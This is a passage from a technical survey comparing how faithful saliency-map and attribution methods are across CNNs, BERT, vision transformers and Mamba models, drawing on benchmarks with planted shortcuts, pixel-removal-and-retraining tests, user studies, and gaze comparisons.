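A network could answer a question using something other than the target object, such as its shadow. To check for this, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which a network can answer only from the object itself, and the scores hardly changed.

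The figures show each method at its best, because the researchers tuned the methods on the benchmark itself. With the usual black baseline, integrated gradients would have scored 0.27 instead of 0.71. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with its inventors' recommended settings. Someone explaining a real network has no masks to tune against. Samek also helped to invent LRP, the highest-scoring method.

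The network's architecture helps explain Grad-CAM's low score. Grad-CAM's averaging step suits networks that also average their feature maps. The Relation Network instead compares the grid's cells in pairs, with the question attached to each pair, so averaging discards the information about which cell mattered. Arras and colleagues also attribute the low score to the averaging. Target size affected the result too. On large objects, Grad-CAM's share rose to 0.29, and it matched the gradient when the researchers counted only how many of the top-ranked pixels lay on the target.

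Arras and colleagues note that their ranking nearly reverses the results of the 2018 randomisation tests, which Grad-CAM and the gradient passed and guided backpropagation failed. They suspect that randomising a network takes the test too far from the prediction being explained. But the two sets of results are compatible, because finding the right object depends mostly on the convolutional layers, which guided backpropagation does reflect.

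Something similar applies to LRP, which did best with the positive-only rule that Sixt and colleagues had criticised. A new question changes the network's activations, so it can change the map even if choosing a different class hardly would. Arras and colleagues explained only the answer that the network gave, and did not check whether the map for "metal" differs from the map for "rubber". Their test could therefore miss a map that hardly depends on the class.

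### The same shortcuts in an LSTM and in BERT

Planted answers are most useful for this subject when researchers plant the same one in two architectures. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this with a BiLSTM and BERT in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They added invented tokens to some of the texts in three collections (short film reviews, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity). In the simplest version, a single token determines the label. In another, the token does so only if a second special token is present, and in the last, the order of two tokens determines the label.

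Both architectures learned the shortcuts almost perfectly, with at least 99.7% accuracy on texts whose label followed the shortcut. Networks trained on the original data got 50% on the same texts, so the other words could not have helped predict the label. Each method is scored by precision, the share of shortcut tokens among its one or two top-ranked tokens. The table gives the average precision over the nine combinations of shortcut and collection. For integrated gradients, it uses the best baseline on each network.

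| Method | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.85 | 0.83 |

On BERT, the simplest method performs best by a wide margin, although other researchers had called it unsuitable because it does not distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. On the BiLSTM, it typically ranked one token of a pair high and the other far down. Integrated gradients has the best average on the BiLSTM, but its lead is small and the best method varies by dataset. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the BiLSTM but scored only 0.35 on one of the two-token shortcuts, so success on an easy cue does not guarantee success on a harder one, even within the same network.

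Bastings and colleagues guess that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. Layer normalisation may explain why multiplying by the input does so much harm. BERT normalises each token's vector before its first attention layer, which makes the gradient-times-input scores cancel, whereas the length of the gradient involves no cancelling. This explanation fits the finding that integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave exactly the same precision as gradient times input on all nine BERT datasets. If normalisation removes the effect of scaling a vector, the gradients along the path from zero differ only in size. But the explanation isn't settled, because gradient times input ranked real words fairly well in Ali and colleagues' BERT models.

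The comparison is limited because each result comes from one training run and BERT differs from the BiLSTM in pretraining as well as architecture. Still, the ranking of the gradient methods reversed between the two models, even though the texts and shortcuts were the same.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A method that finds a planted cue, such as a watermark, may do badly on the subtler features of a real bird. A simple test on natural data is to replace the pixels that a map ranks highest with grey and measure how far accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall only because the altered photographs are unlike the images the network was trained on.

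In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) computed a saliency map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured their accuracy. Accuracy should fall steeply if the maps are good. They tested 18 variants of the methods on three collections of photographs, training five new ResNet-50 networks each time.

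A control that removes pixels at random shows how much the retraining matters. On ImageNet, the network's accuracy is 76.68% with intact images. It falls to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels are removed, but a network retrained on such images reaches 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the original network was trained on. Photographs are so redundant that a tenth of the pixels is enough for most of the task.

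The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than removing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages noisy maps, did worse than a single map. Only two variants of SmoothGrad clearly beat random removal, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance.

However, the retrained networks differ from the network that produced the maps. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network that relies entirely on feature $x_1$, and a map that correctly identifies it. If $x_2$ carries the same information, a network retrained without $x_1$ will use $x_2$ and lose no accuracy, so the correct map will fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a fall in accuracy is good evidence that the removed pixels were informative, and that testing several levels of removal should reveal the point at which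 redundant features run out. A steep fall in accuracy is therefore easier to interpret than a flat line, but the paper became well known for its flat lines.

The smoothness of a map can also affect its result. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested maps by removing pixels from small photographs and retraining the network. For integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, the retrained network performed no worse until 70% of the pixels were gone, whereas Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The researchers suspected that smooth maps had an advantage. When they blurred their own method's maps, its score rose to match Grad-CAM's.

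Song, Cha and Seo (2023) generalised this suspicion in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring a map without using the network or the data cannot add information about the network, yet it often improved the score in their experiments, and blurrier maps tended to do better on three image collections. The reason is probably redundancy again. A new network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but it can't recover a solid patch. The test therefore partly measures how well a method removes whole regions, which puts methods that score pixels one by one at a disadvantage.

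### Scores for decoder language models

Retraining a large language model for every map is infeasible, so researchers return to altering the trained model's input. To compute one popular score, they keep each word with a probability equal to its importance, blank out the rest, and measure how close the model's predictions stay to the originals.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this rewards methods for keeping more words. On long film reviews, gradient-based maps for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept 18 to 21 words on average and scored about 0.09. A map of random numbers kept 80 words and scored 0.13. Their correction raises every importance score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ words hits the same target $\pi$ for every method:

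$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 keep half the words on average. Squaring the scores to 0.64 and 0.04 lowers that to 34% without changing their ranking. The researchers repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve.

With the correction, random maps fall to last place on both models tested, Llama and Mistral, but no method is clearly best. Last-layer attention weights score 0.493 on Llama, against 0.500 to 0.505 for the four gradient-based methods, and on Mistral they rank in the middle of that group. The methods beat random maps mainly when more than half of the words remain, so they aren't much help in finding the few words that mattered most.

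The companion score measures the effect of removing the important words instead of keeping them, and random maps still beat several methods on it. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, has the best average on both models. On Llama, that lead depends on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the scores are several times larger than elsewhere. Over the other four datasets, plain attention averages 0.57 and the new method 0.55. All these figures come from blanking out word vectors without retraining, so the problem Hooker and colleagues raised still applies.

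Decoder models raise another difficulty because they generate their answers one token at a time. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that the usual approach adds up the prompt's direct influence on each generated token and leaves out influence that passes through earlier generated tokens. If a prompt word determines an intermediate result, and that result alone determines the final answer, this approach attributes none of the answer to the prompt word. They trace these chains through a graph and report average improvements of up to 40% in faithfulness. To keep the sums stable, they discard negative influence and treat the rest as linear, much as attention rollout does.

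### Radiologists' outlines

Radiologists can outline the disease in a medical image, and researchers can check a saliency map against that outline. A poor match may mean that the map misrepresents the network or that the network relies on something other than the disease. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A faithful map of that network would miss the fracture and score badly, while a map that only traced the bones might score well. Agreement with experts is therefore evidence of plausibility, as Zhou and colleagues also argue. It is evidence of faithfulness only if something else shows that the network uses the disease itself, which is usually what the hospital wanted to learn from the map.

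Grad-CAM's ranking depends heavily on the answer researchers test it against. It came last in CLEVR-XAI but near the top in the retraining test. Its coarse, smooth maps suit the removal of solid patches but can't fit a tiny sphere. Integrated gradients did well on CLEVR-XAI but no better than chance in the retraining test, where its scattered pixels count against it. The shape of the maps probably explains these differences better than anything the networks were doing, which is a reason to distrust a ranking based on one benchmark.

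### Whether the maps help anyone

The experiments with users gave more consistent results. In the 2020 study of model bugs, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model. Models with mislabelled training data got median ratings of 1 or 2, but participants rejected them mostly because the predictions were wrong. When a model relied on the background, most participants said that the saliency map had not highlighted what they expected, but ratings varied and some people still recommended the model.

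The 2022 study had 200 participants, only half of whom were warned about possible spurious cues. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating for a defective model was 3 with or without the warning. Only the group with both the warning and TCAV rejected such a model. TCAV scores concepts named by people, such as stripes, instead of pixels.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 people without a background in machine learning into nine groups. Eight groups saw explanations of a bird classifier's predictions, and one saw only the predictions. All the participants then judged which images the classifier would get right. The five groups with heat maps did not do significantly better than the group with no explanation. They rated the maps' usefulness at about 2 out of 9, while ratings were 6 to 7 for TCAV and for two methods that explain a prediction by contrasting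 it with other possible answers.

Despite the paper's title, none of the heat maps showed attention weights. They came from LRP, SmoothGrad, LIME, CAM and Grad-CAM, applied to VGG-16, a CNN without an attention layer. Akula and Zhu chose image classification because they assumed such maps are faithful there, but the tests on planted cues give little reason to assume this. Predicting a classifier's mistakes also doesn't measure faithfulness. People can fail at it with an accurate map they don't know how to read, and they could succeed with Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong.

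## The same methods compared on several architectures

When Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted the same shortcuts in a BiLSTM and in BERT, the ranking of the gradient methods reversed between the two models. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, using ImageNet photographs, to test whether a method that does well on a CNN also does well on other architectures.

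### Eight image networks

ResNet-50 is the only plain CNN of the eight. ViT-B/16 is the standard vision transformer, in which every patch can attend to every other. The other six are later designs, mostly meant to reduce the computation attention requires. Swin-B restricts attention to small windows. In PVT-v2, patches attend to a shrunken copy of the image, and MaxViT alternates between local blocks and a sparse grid that spans the whole image. MobileViT mixes convolution with attention. The two EfficientViT networks use linear attention, which drops the softmax so that computation grows in proportion to the number of patches instead of its square.

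Most of the 13 methods also appeared in earlier tests. An exception is Grad-CAM++, a version of Grad-CAM that gives every position in a feature map its own weight.

The main score is the pointing game, which counts a hit if the map's highest-valued pixel lies inside a rectangle drawn around the object. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be large, so a random pixel scores a hit 61% of the time. A map that always peaked in the middle of the picture would probably do better, but the benchmark doesn't include that control. The dense-mask version measures the share of the map's total value that falls within the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18.

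Both scores measure overlap with the object, not faithfulness. If a network recognises birds by the sky behind them, a faithful map should highlight the sky and so score poorly on the pointing game.

In the table, each cell gives the pointing-game score, then the dense-mask score.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.51 |
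| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.49 / 0.44 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.84 / 0.43 | 0.88 / 0.42 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.70 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.43 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 / 0.43 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.44 / 0.28 |
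| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 / 0.38 | 0.92 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.27 | 0.56 / 0.30 |

The ranking of the methods on one network was only weakly related to their ranking on another. The rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. It was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

Most of the change in ranking, including the largest reversals, comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, the two methods that depend on the last feature map. Without them, the published pointing-game scores have a correlation of 0.87 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, and an average of about 0.6 over all pairs of architectures. The other nine methods therefore keep much of their order.

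The nine methods keep their order across architectures, but how well they work varies. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and gradient times input scored 0.82 to 0.92 on ResNet-50, but only 0.56 to 0.67 on ViT, Swin, PVT and MaxViT, which is about the random level. SmoothGrad scored 0.70 to 0.92 on the same four networks, so noise in the gradient probably causes part of the drop.

### Grad-CAM and linear attention

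Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on ViT-B/16, even though its derivation is based on networks that average their last feature maps to compute the class score, and ViT-B/16 uses a classification token instead. On EfficientViT-B2 it scored 0.55, below the random level, and its dense-mask score was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for the plain gradient.

EfficientViT's last layer still has a 7 by 7 spatial grid, the same size as Swin's, so a missing spatial map can't be the explanation. Nishankar and colleagues blame linear attention, which lets every cell of the grid draw on the whole image. Grad-CAM assumes that a cell in the top left corner represents the top left of the photograph, but with linear attention that cell may contain little information about that area. As evidence, they measured how much feature strength varies across the grid in 20 images. The standard deviation divided by the mean was 0.29 for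 EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin.

Attention that spans the whole image can't fully explain Grad-CAM's poor result on EfficientViT, because ViT-B/16 and MaxViT also have it and Grad-CAM did well on both. EfficientViT differs from the other networks in more than its attention, so a cleaner test would replace its attention with ordinary attention and retrain it.

Grad-CAM's score of 1.00 on Swin, MaxViT and MobileViT falls to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55 on the dense-mask score. Each cell in a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of the photograph, so the map is too coarse to follow an outline. VarGrad, which takes the variance of gradient maps across noisy copies of the image, equals or beats Grad-CAM on the dense-mask score for five of the eight networks.

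### Grad-CAM++ and a small denominator

Grad-CAM++ scored 0.97 on the CNN but 0.49 on ViT-B/16, where Grad-CAM had no such trouble. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, which evens out its fluctuations. Grad-CAM++ instead weights position $(i,j)$ of feature map $A^k$ by a ratio of higher derivatives of the class score $S_c$:

$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij}=\frac{\dfrac{\partial^2S_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\dfrac{\partial^2S_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}+\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}\dfrac{\partial^3S_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

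In a transformer, the class score depends on the patches through a softmax. The terms summed in the denominator can then be negative, which can bring the denominator close to zero. For example, if the second derivative is 0.1 and the sum is −0.19, the weight is $0.1/(0.2-0.19)=10$. If the sum changes slightly to −0.21, the weight becomes −10.

If this account is right, Grad-CAM++ maps should be unstable as well as misplaced. Nishankar and colleagues measured the largest change in a map when they altered the image slightly. On ViT-B/16 it averaged 17.2 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.9 for Grad-CAM, while on Swin both were about 0.2. A few images produced most of the instability. In a second run on 100 images, the median for Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 was 2.0, but the worst image reached 523. On MaxViT, 78 of the 100 Grad-CAM++ maps were constant, so they highlighted no region. The researchers conclude that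 Grad-CAM++ fails where attention is dense and global, because many positions then add terms that can cancel.

The pattern fits only loosely, because patches in PVT-v2 can also draw on a shrunken version of the whole image, yet Grad-CAM++ was stable there. The measurements also depend on the software. Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main run and 0.27 in the second, which used different code. The failure is also narrower than one would conclude from the 0.49 alone. Grad-CAM++ has a dense-mask score of 0.44 on ViT-B/16, higher than SmoothGrad's 0.40, so its highest pixel is often in the wrong place while much of the rest of the map lies on the object.

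### Methods that ran on one network

Attention rollout and AttnLRP appear in the benchmark only for ViT-B/16. Rollout takes its map from the classification token's row, and the other six transformers have no classification token. Several also have attention matrices that can't be multiplied across layers. Swin computes a separate matrix for each window, and PVT-v2's matrices are not square because it has fewer keys than queries.

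AttnLRP's published rules cover ordinary softmax attention. The software would have run on the other transformers with generic rules, but the scores would have come from a different method, so Nishankar and colleagues left those table cells empty. An engineer who replaces ViT-B/16 with Swin gets no AttnLRP map until someone works out the missing rules.

On ViT-B/16, rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods, with an average change of 0.09, though any nearly flat map would be stable. Rollout scored only 0.64 in the pointing game. AttnLRP scored 0.83, behind Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad.

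### What the benchmark leaves open

The benchmark also included a test meant to measure faithfulness. For each image, it altered 20 random sets of 224 pixels and correlated the change in the network's output with the total importance assigned to the altered pixels. The average correlations all lay between −0.072 and 0.085 and did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.57).

This result is weak evidence for or against the methods. The altered pixels make up less than half a percent of the image, so altering them may hardly change the network's output. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers scatter by about 0.23, almost exactly the scatter the benchmark found between images. A second measure of faithfulness gave Grad-CAM a score of 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT, but it did not separate the methods reliably either. The reversals in the benchmark therefore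 concern which parts of the image the maps highlight, and whether the maps are faithful remains open.

Each result comes from a single random seed. The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size may explain some differences that seem to come from architecture. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge this and draw conclusions only about the direction of the failures.

The sample size is also in some doubt. The reported sample is 1,000 images for every network, but 43 of the 44 pointing-game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT and the two EfficientViTs are multiples of 0.02. An average over 50 images is always a multiple of 0.02, while an average over 1,000, rounded to two decimals, would be one only about half the time. If some scores do rest on 50 images, a gap like the one between 0.55 and 0.61 could be chance. The fall from 0.98 to 0.55 is too large to be chance, and it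 also appears in the dense-mask scores.

### Two CNNs, and two copies of one CNN

Saliency maps can change a good deal even when the architecture stays the same. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. For each condition, they trained two separate copies of Inception v3 and a DenseNet-121, another CNN. Then they used SSIM to compare the maps that eight saliency methods gave for the same X-ray on different networks.

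For pneumonia, every method's maps agreed better between the two copies of Inception v3 than between Inception v3 and DenseNet-121. But most of the disagreement was already present between the two copies. SmoothGrad's maps had a similarity of only 0.27 between the copies and 0.18 between the architectures. For pneumothorax, SmoothGrad's maps agreed slightly better between architectures than between copies.

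The most consistent method was XRAI, which uses integrated gradients to score whole regions of an image. Its similarity for pneumonia was 0.84 between copies and 0.75 between architectures. But XRAI's maps also stayed similar when Arun and colleagues randomised the network's weights, so some of this consistency comes from something other than what the networks had learned. Guided backpropagation passed the same test, despite its reputation for failing such tests. A method passed if its maps from before and after randomisation were less similar than its maps of two different X-rays. This may be a lenient standard, because chest X-rays resemble one another.

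As with the attention of separately trained networks, maps that disagree can each be faithful to their own network. But a doctor who sees one of these maps can't tell which parts would reappear if the hospital retrained the network. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found the same problem in networks that diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the eye. The median correlation between maps from separately trained copies was generally between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and Inception v3 and higher for ResNet50 and Xception, so the architecture affects how repeatable a map is.

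Arun and colleagues also compared the maps with outlines of the disease. For both diseases, only XRAI did significantly better than the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, which is the same image for every patient. Networks trained to locate the disease did better than any of the eight methods.

### Mamba's implicit attention

Researchers have also carried these methods to networks without any attention. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, is a state space model, a kind of recurrent network whose hidden state changes by a linear rule. It handles each channel (one coordinate of the token vectors) separately. If $x_t$ is the channel's value at token $t$ and $h_t$ the hidden state, then

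$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t,\qquad y_t=C_th_t$$

Earlier state space models used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every step. Mamba recomputes them from the tokens, so the text affects how much of the past the state retains.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, rewrote this recurrence as a weighted sum. Substituting each state into the next gives

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\tilde\alpha_{ij}x_j,\qquad \tilde\alpha_{ij}=C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}A_k\Big)B_j$$

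Suppose the state is a single number, $B$ and $C$ are always 1, and $A_2=A_3=0.5$. The third output is then $0.25x_1+0.5x_2+x_3$. If a different third token changes $A_3$ to 0.1, the output is $0.05x_1+0.1x_2+x_3$. The weights on the first two tokens shrink because an early token's contribution is multiplied by $A$ at every later step up to the output.

The numbers $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ form a matrix that resembles the attention matrix of a decoder, since each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. There is no softmax, so the entries can be negative and need not sum to one. A small vision Mamba has 384 of these matrices per layer, one for each channel, while a comparable transformer has 3 attention matrices per layer, one for each head. Ali and colleagues average the matrices over the channels and apply rollout to the averages.

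Ali and colleagues tested the maps by removing image patches from the highest score down and tracking the network's accuracy. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 18.8% for rollout on Mamba and 20.6% on a transformer of similar size. When they removed patches from the lowest score up, where higher is better, Mamba again had the lower figure, 41.9% against 43.5%. Mamba may cope less well with blacked-out patches, which would lower both figures. Ali and colleagues say that such scores compare methods on one model and cannot show that one model is more explainable than another.

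The order of the sequence also biases the maps. Averaged over the test images, patches close to the classification token influenced it more than patches further away.

### Old objections to the new matrix

Ali and two colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* in both their original paper and a follow-up. They reply that researchers use attention matrices to explain transformers anyway. That is a reason to expect the Mamba matrices to be useful, but it does not answer Jain and Wallace's objections, most of which also apply to the Mamba matrices.

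Mixed states are as much of a problem in Mamba as in a BiLSTM, even in the first layer, because Mamba runs a short convolution over neighbouring tokens before the recurrence. Like an attention weight, $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ leaves out the size of the value it multiplies and what later layers do with the result.

In theory, the weights can change more freely. Within one channel, each $x_j$ is a single number, so a row of $T$ weights can change in at least $T-1$ independent directions without changing $y_i$. As with transformers, the network may not be able to produce all of these alternatives.

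Another difficulty is that the matrix can be defined in more than one way. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, point out that $\tilde\alpha$ describes only the recurrence and leaves out the convolution, the activation function, and a gate that multiplies the output by another quantity computed from the input. They include all of these in a fuller matrix, $H=W\tilde\alpha ZM$, where $W$ stands for the gate, $Z$ for the activation function and $M$ for the convolution. They report that $H$ gives better explanations than $\tilde\alpha$ alone for both images and text, and they derive similar matrices for other recurrent designs such as RWKV and Griffin.

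Writing a product of two inputs as a matrix involves a choice. If a layer multiplies $a=2$ by $b=3$, an analyst can call 3 the weight on $a$ or 2 the weight on $b$. The output is 6 either way, but the credit goes to a different input. The fuller matrix accounts for more of the layer, but other matrices would too.

Attention sinks should be less of a problem in Mamba. It has no softmax, so all the weights of a channel can be close to zero at once, and an idle channel does not need a sink.

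Pitorro and Treviso (2025) argue in *LaTIM* that the earlier tools for Mamba do not explicitly separate the contributions of individual tokens. They propose a decomposition that does so for both Mamba and its successor, Mamba-2.

### What MambaLRP had to repair

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (*MambaLRP*, 2024) think that attention-style maps of Mamba share the limitations of attention as an explanation. They started from gradient times input instead and found three places where conservation fails. *XAI for Transformers* had done the same kind of analysis for attention heads and layer normalisation.

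The first is Mamba's activation function, SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{SiLU}(x)=x\,\sigma(x),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac1{1+e^{-x}}$$

At $x=2$ the SiLU activation $x\sigma(x)$ outputs 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18 because $\sigma(x)$ also grows with $x$. MambaLRP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, which brings the score back to 1.76. Conservation also fails in the recurrence because $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the tokens, so MambaLRP treats them as constants too. The gate is a product, so gradient times input counts its relevance twice. MambaLRP corrects this by treating half of the product as a constant.

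Like the repaired rules for transformers, MambaLRP needs only one backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored each method by removing parts of the input, once from least to most relevant and once from most to least relevant, and taking the difference between the areas under the two output curves. A random order scores about zero. The table gives the results for a vision Mamba on ImageNet.

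| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.217 |
| Rollout of the implicit attention | 2.427 |
| Implicit attention combined with gradients | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 4.715 |
| MambaLRP without the rule for SiLU | 4.618 |
| MambaLRP without the rule for the gate | 4.022 |
| MambaLRP without the rule for the recurrence | 0.144 |

Gradient times input ranked words fairly well in BERT, but on this network it does no better than a random order. Nearly all of the improvement depends on the rule for the recurrence.

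Because that rule holds $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ constant, it treats Mamba as if it were one of the older state space models, in which these quantities do not depend on the text. In the numerical example, the third token cut the first token's weight from 0.25 to 0.05, but the rule gives the third token no credit for doing so. Holding attention weights constant in a transformer has the same drawback.

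The experiments on text also show that size alone can reverse a result. On film reviews, SmoothGrad scored 1.38 with a Mamba of 130 million parameters, −0.38 with one of 1.4 billion and −0.68 with one of 2.8 billion. A negative score means the method ranked the words worse than chance. The same reversal occurred on all four text collections. The unequal sizes of the networks in the 2026 benchmark are therefore a serious limitation.

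### Maps and human gaze

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared a CNN, a vision transformer and a vision Mamba with records of where people looked. The gaze data came from 25 people without ornithology training looking at birds, one radiologist reading chest X-rays, and 20 people looking at faces. Agreement with gaze measures plausibility, and the researchers say that resembling a human does not make a network or method better.

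They converted each map and gaze record into a probability distribution and compared the two. In the table, the first number in each cell is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so 1 means the distributions are identical and 0 means they don't overlap. The second is Pearson's correlation over the pixels. Score-CAM resembles Grad-CAM but finds its weights by running the network on masked images instead of using gradients.

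| Network and method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
| ViT-Base, relevance weighted by gradients | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.46 |
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.82 / −0.01 | 0.36 / −0.11 |

Vision Mamba has the highest overlap on the X-rays but a correlation of about zero, a combination that two widely spread maps produce. Stefani and colleagues instead take it to mean that the map finds the right region but gets the intensities wrong. This is hard to accept, because if both maps were concentrated on the same part of the X-ray, both would be low everywhere else, and this alone would make the correlation positive. Vision Mamba was also the least accurate network on the X-rays, at 63.6%, compared with 81.3% for ViT-Base.

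The study can't isolate the effect of architecture, because it used different methods on each architecture. On ResNet-50, changing only the method from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM raised the overlap on X-rays from 0.55 to 0.74. That increase is larger than the difference between ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM and ViT-Base. The training also differed, since the researchers froze all of Vision Mamba except its last layer and classification token.

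Their account of MambaLRP also differs from the original. They describe a rule that holds the gate constant and sends all the relevance down the other path. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared that kind of rule with halving the product and found that halving worked better.

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, kept the architecture fixed and varied the method. They compared seven kinds of map from vision transformers with human gaze, including gaze data for 284 photographs of Mexican buildings. On the buildings, the average correlation ranged from 0.39 for Grad-CAM to 0.49 for their own method, which combines attention weights with gradients and filters out the weaker values. Grad-CAM came last on three of the four gaze measures. It also did worst when they removed the highest-scored parts of the image first and measured how far the network's output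 fell.

That result does not contradict Grad-CAM's 0.93 on ViT-B/16, because the two studies used different images and different trained networks. The 0.93 still needs cautious interpretation, because a coarse map can easily peak somewhere on a large object yet be a poor guide to which patches the network needs.

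## What researchers infer from this record about newer models

Researchers who study newer methods and networks draw different lessons from the history of saliency maps and attention weights. Some expect the next generation of methods to disappoint in the same way. Others blame the earlier failures on missing controls or point to methods that kept working after a change of architecture, and some want to train models so that their explanations are faithful from the start.

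### The argument from past failures

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make the pessimistic case. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal parts of a network that produce its behaviour. They compare large networks to the weather, which nobody predicts by following single molecules, and they list five disappointments:

- pictures of what single neurons respond to, which are often too strange to read
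- saliency maps
- a neuron in BERT whose apparent meaning vanished on another dataset
- a months-long study of the language model Chinchilla that only partly explained how it did one task
- sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests

They conclude that the field should get fewer resources, in line with this track record.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's entry on saliency maps is too simple because it treats them as one method whose output "barely changed" when researchers randomised layers of a network. In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, gradient maps did change, and the clearest failure was guided backpropagation, partly because of a bug. Saliency maps also belong to a different line of research from mechanistic work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) separates methods for explaining why a model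 made one decision, such as Grad-CAM, from mechanistic work on how a model solves a whole class of problems, so a failure of Grad-CAM would be only indirect evidence about mechanistic work.

The list is also weak evidence of how often the methods fail, because a critic with a hundred methods to choose from could name five failures whether 10% or 90% of them had failed. The failures also have little in common. The Chinchilla study was slow and incomplete, the BERT neuron's apparent meaning depended on the dataset, and guided backpropagation mostly redraws the image. These problems give little reason to expect a sparse autoencoder to miss harmful requests. If the poor record of earlier methods counts against every new one, it also counts against representation engineering, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons.

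In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) describes the same three stages in research on saliency maps, attention weights and explanation methods for graph networks, which process linked items such as the atoms of a molecule. Researchers first demonstrated a new method in a simple setting, others then found tests that cast doubt on it, and further tests contradicted each other. Chaszczewicz concludes that nobody should trust an explanation without evidence for the task at hand, but does not claim that every method fails.

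The simple gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues first tried on one CNN in 2013, has held up reasonably well on graph neural networks, a very different kind of network. Chaszczewicz reports that it did best overall when Amara and colleagues compared methods on ten real-world graph datasets, though another comparison favoured a method designed for graphs.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

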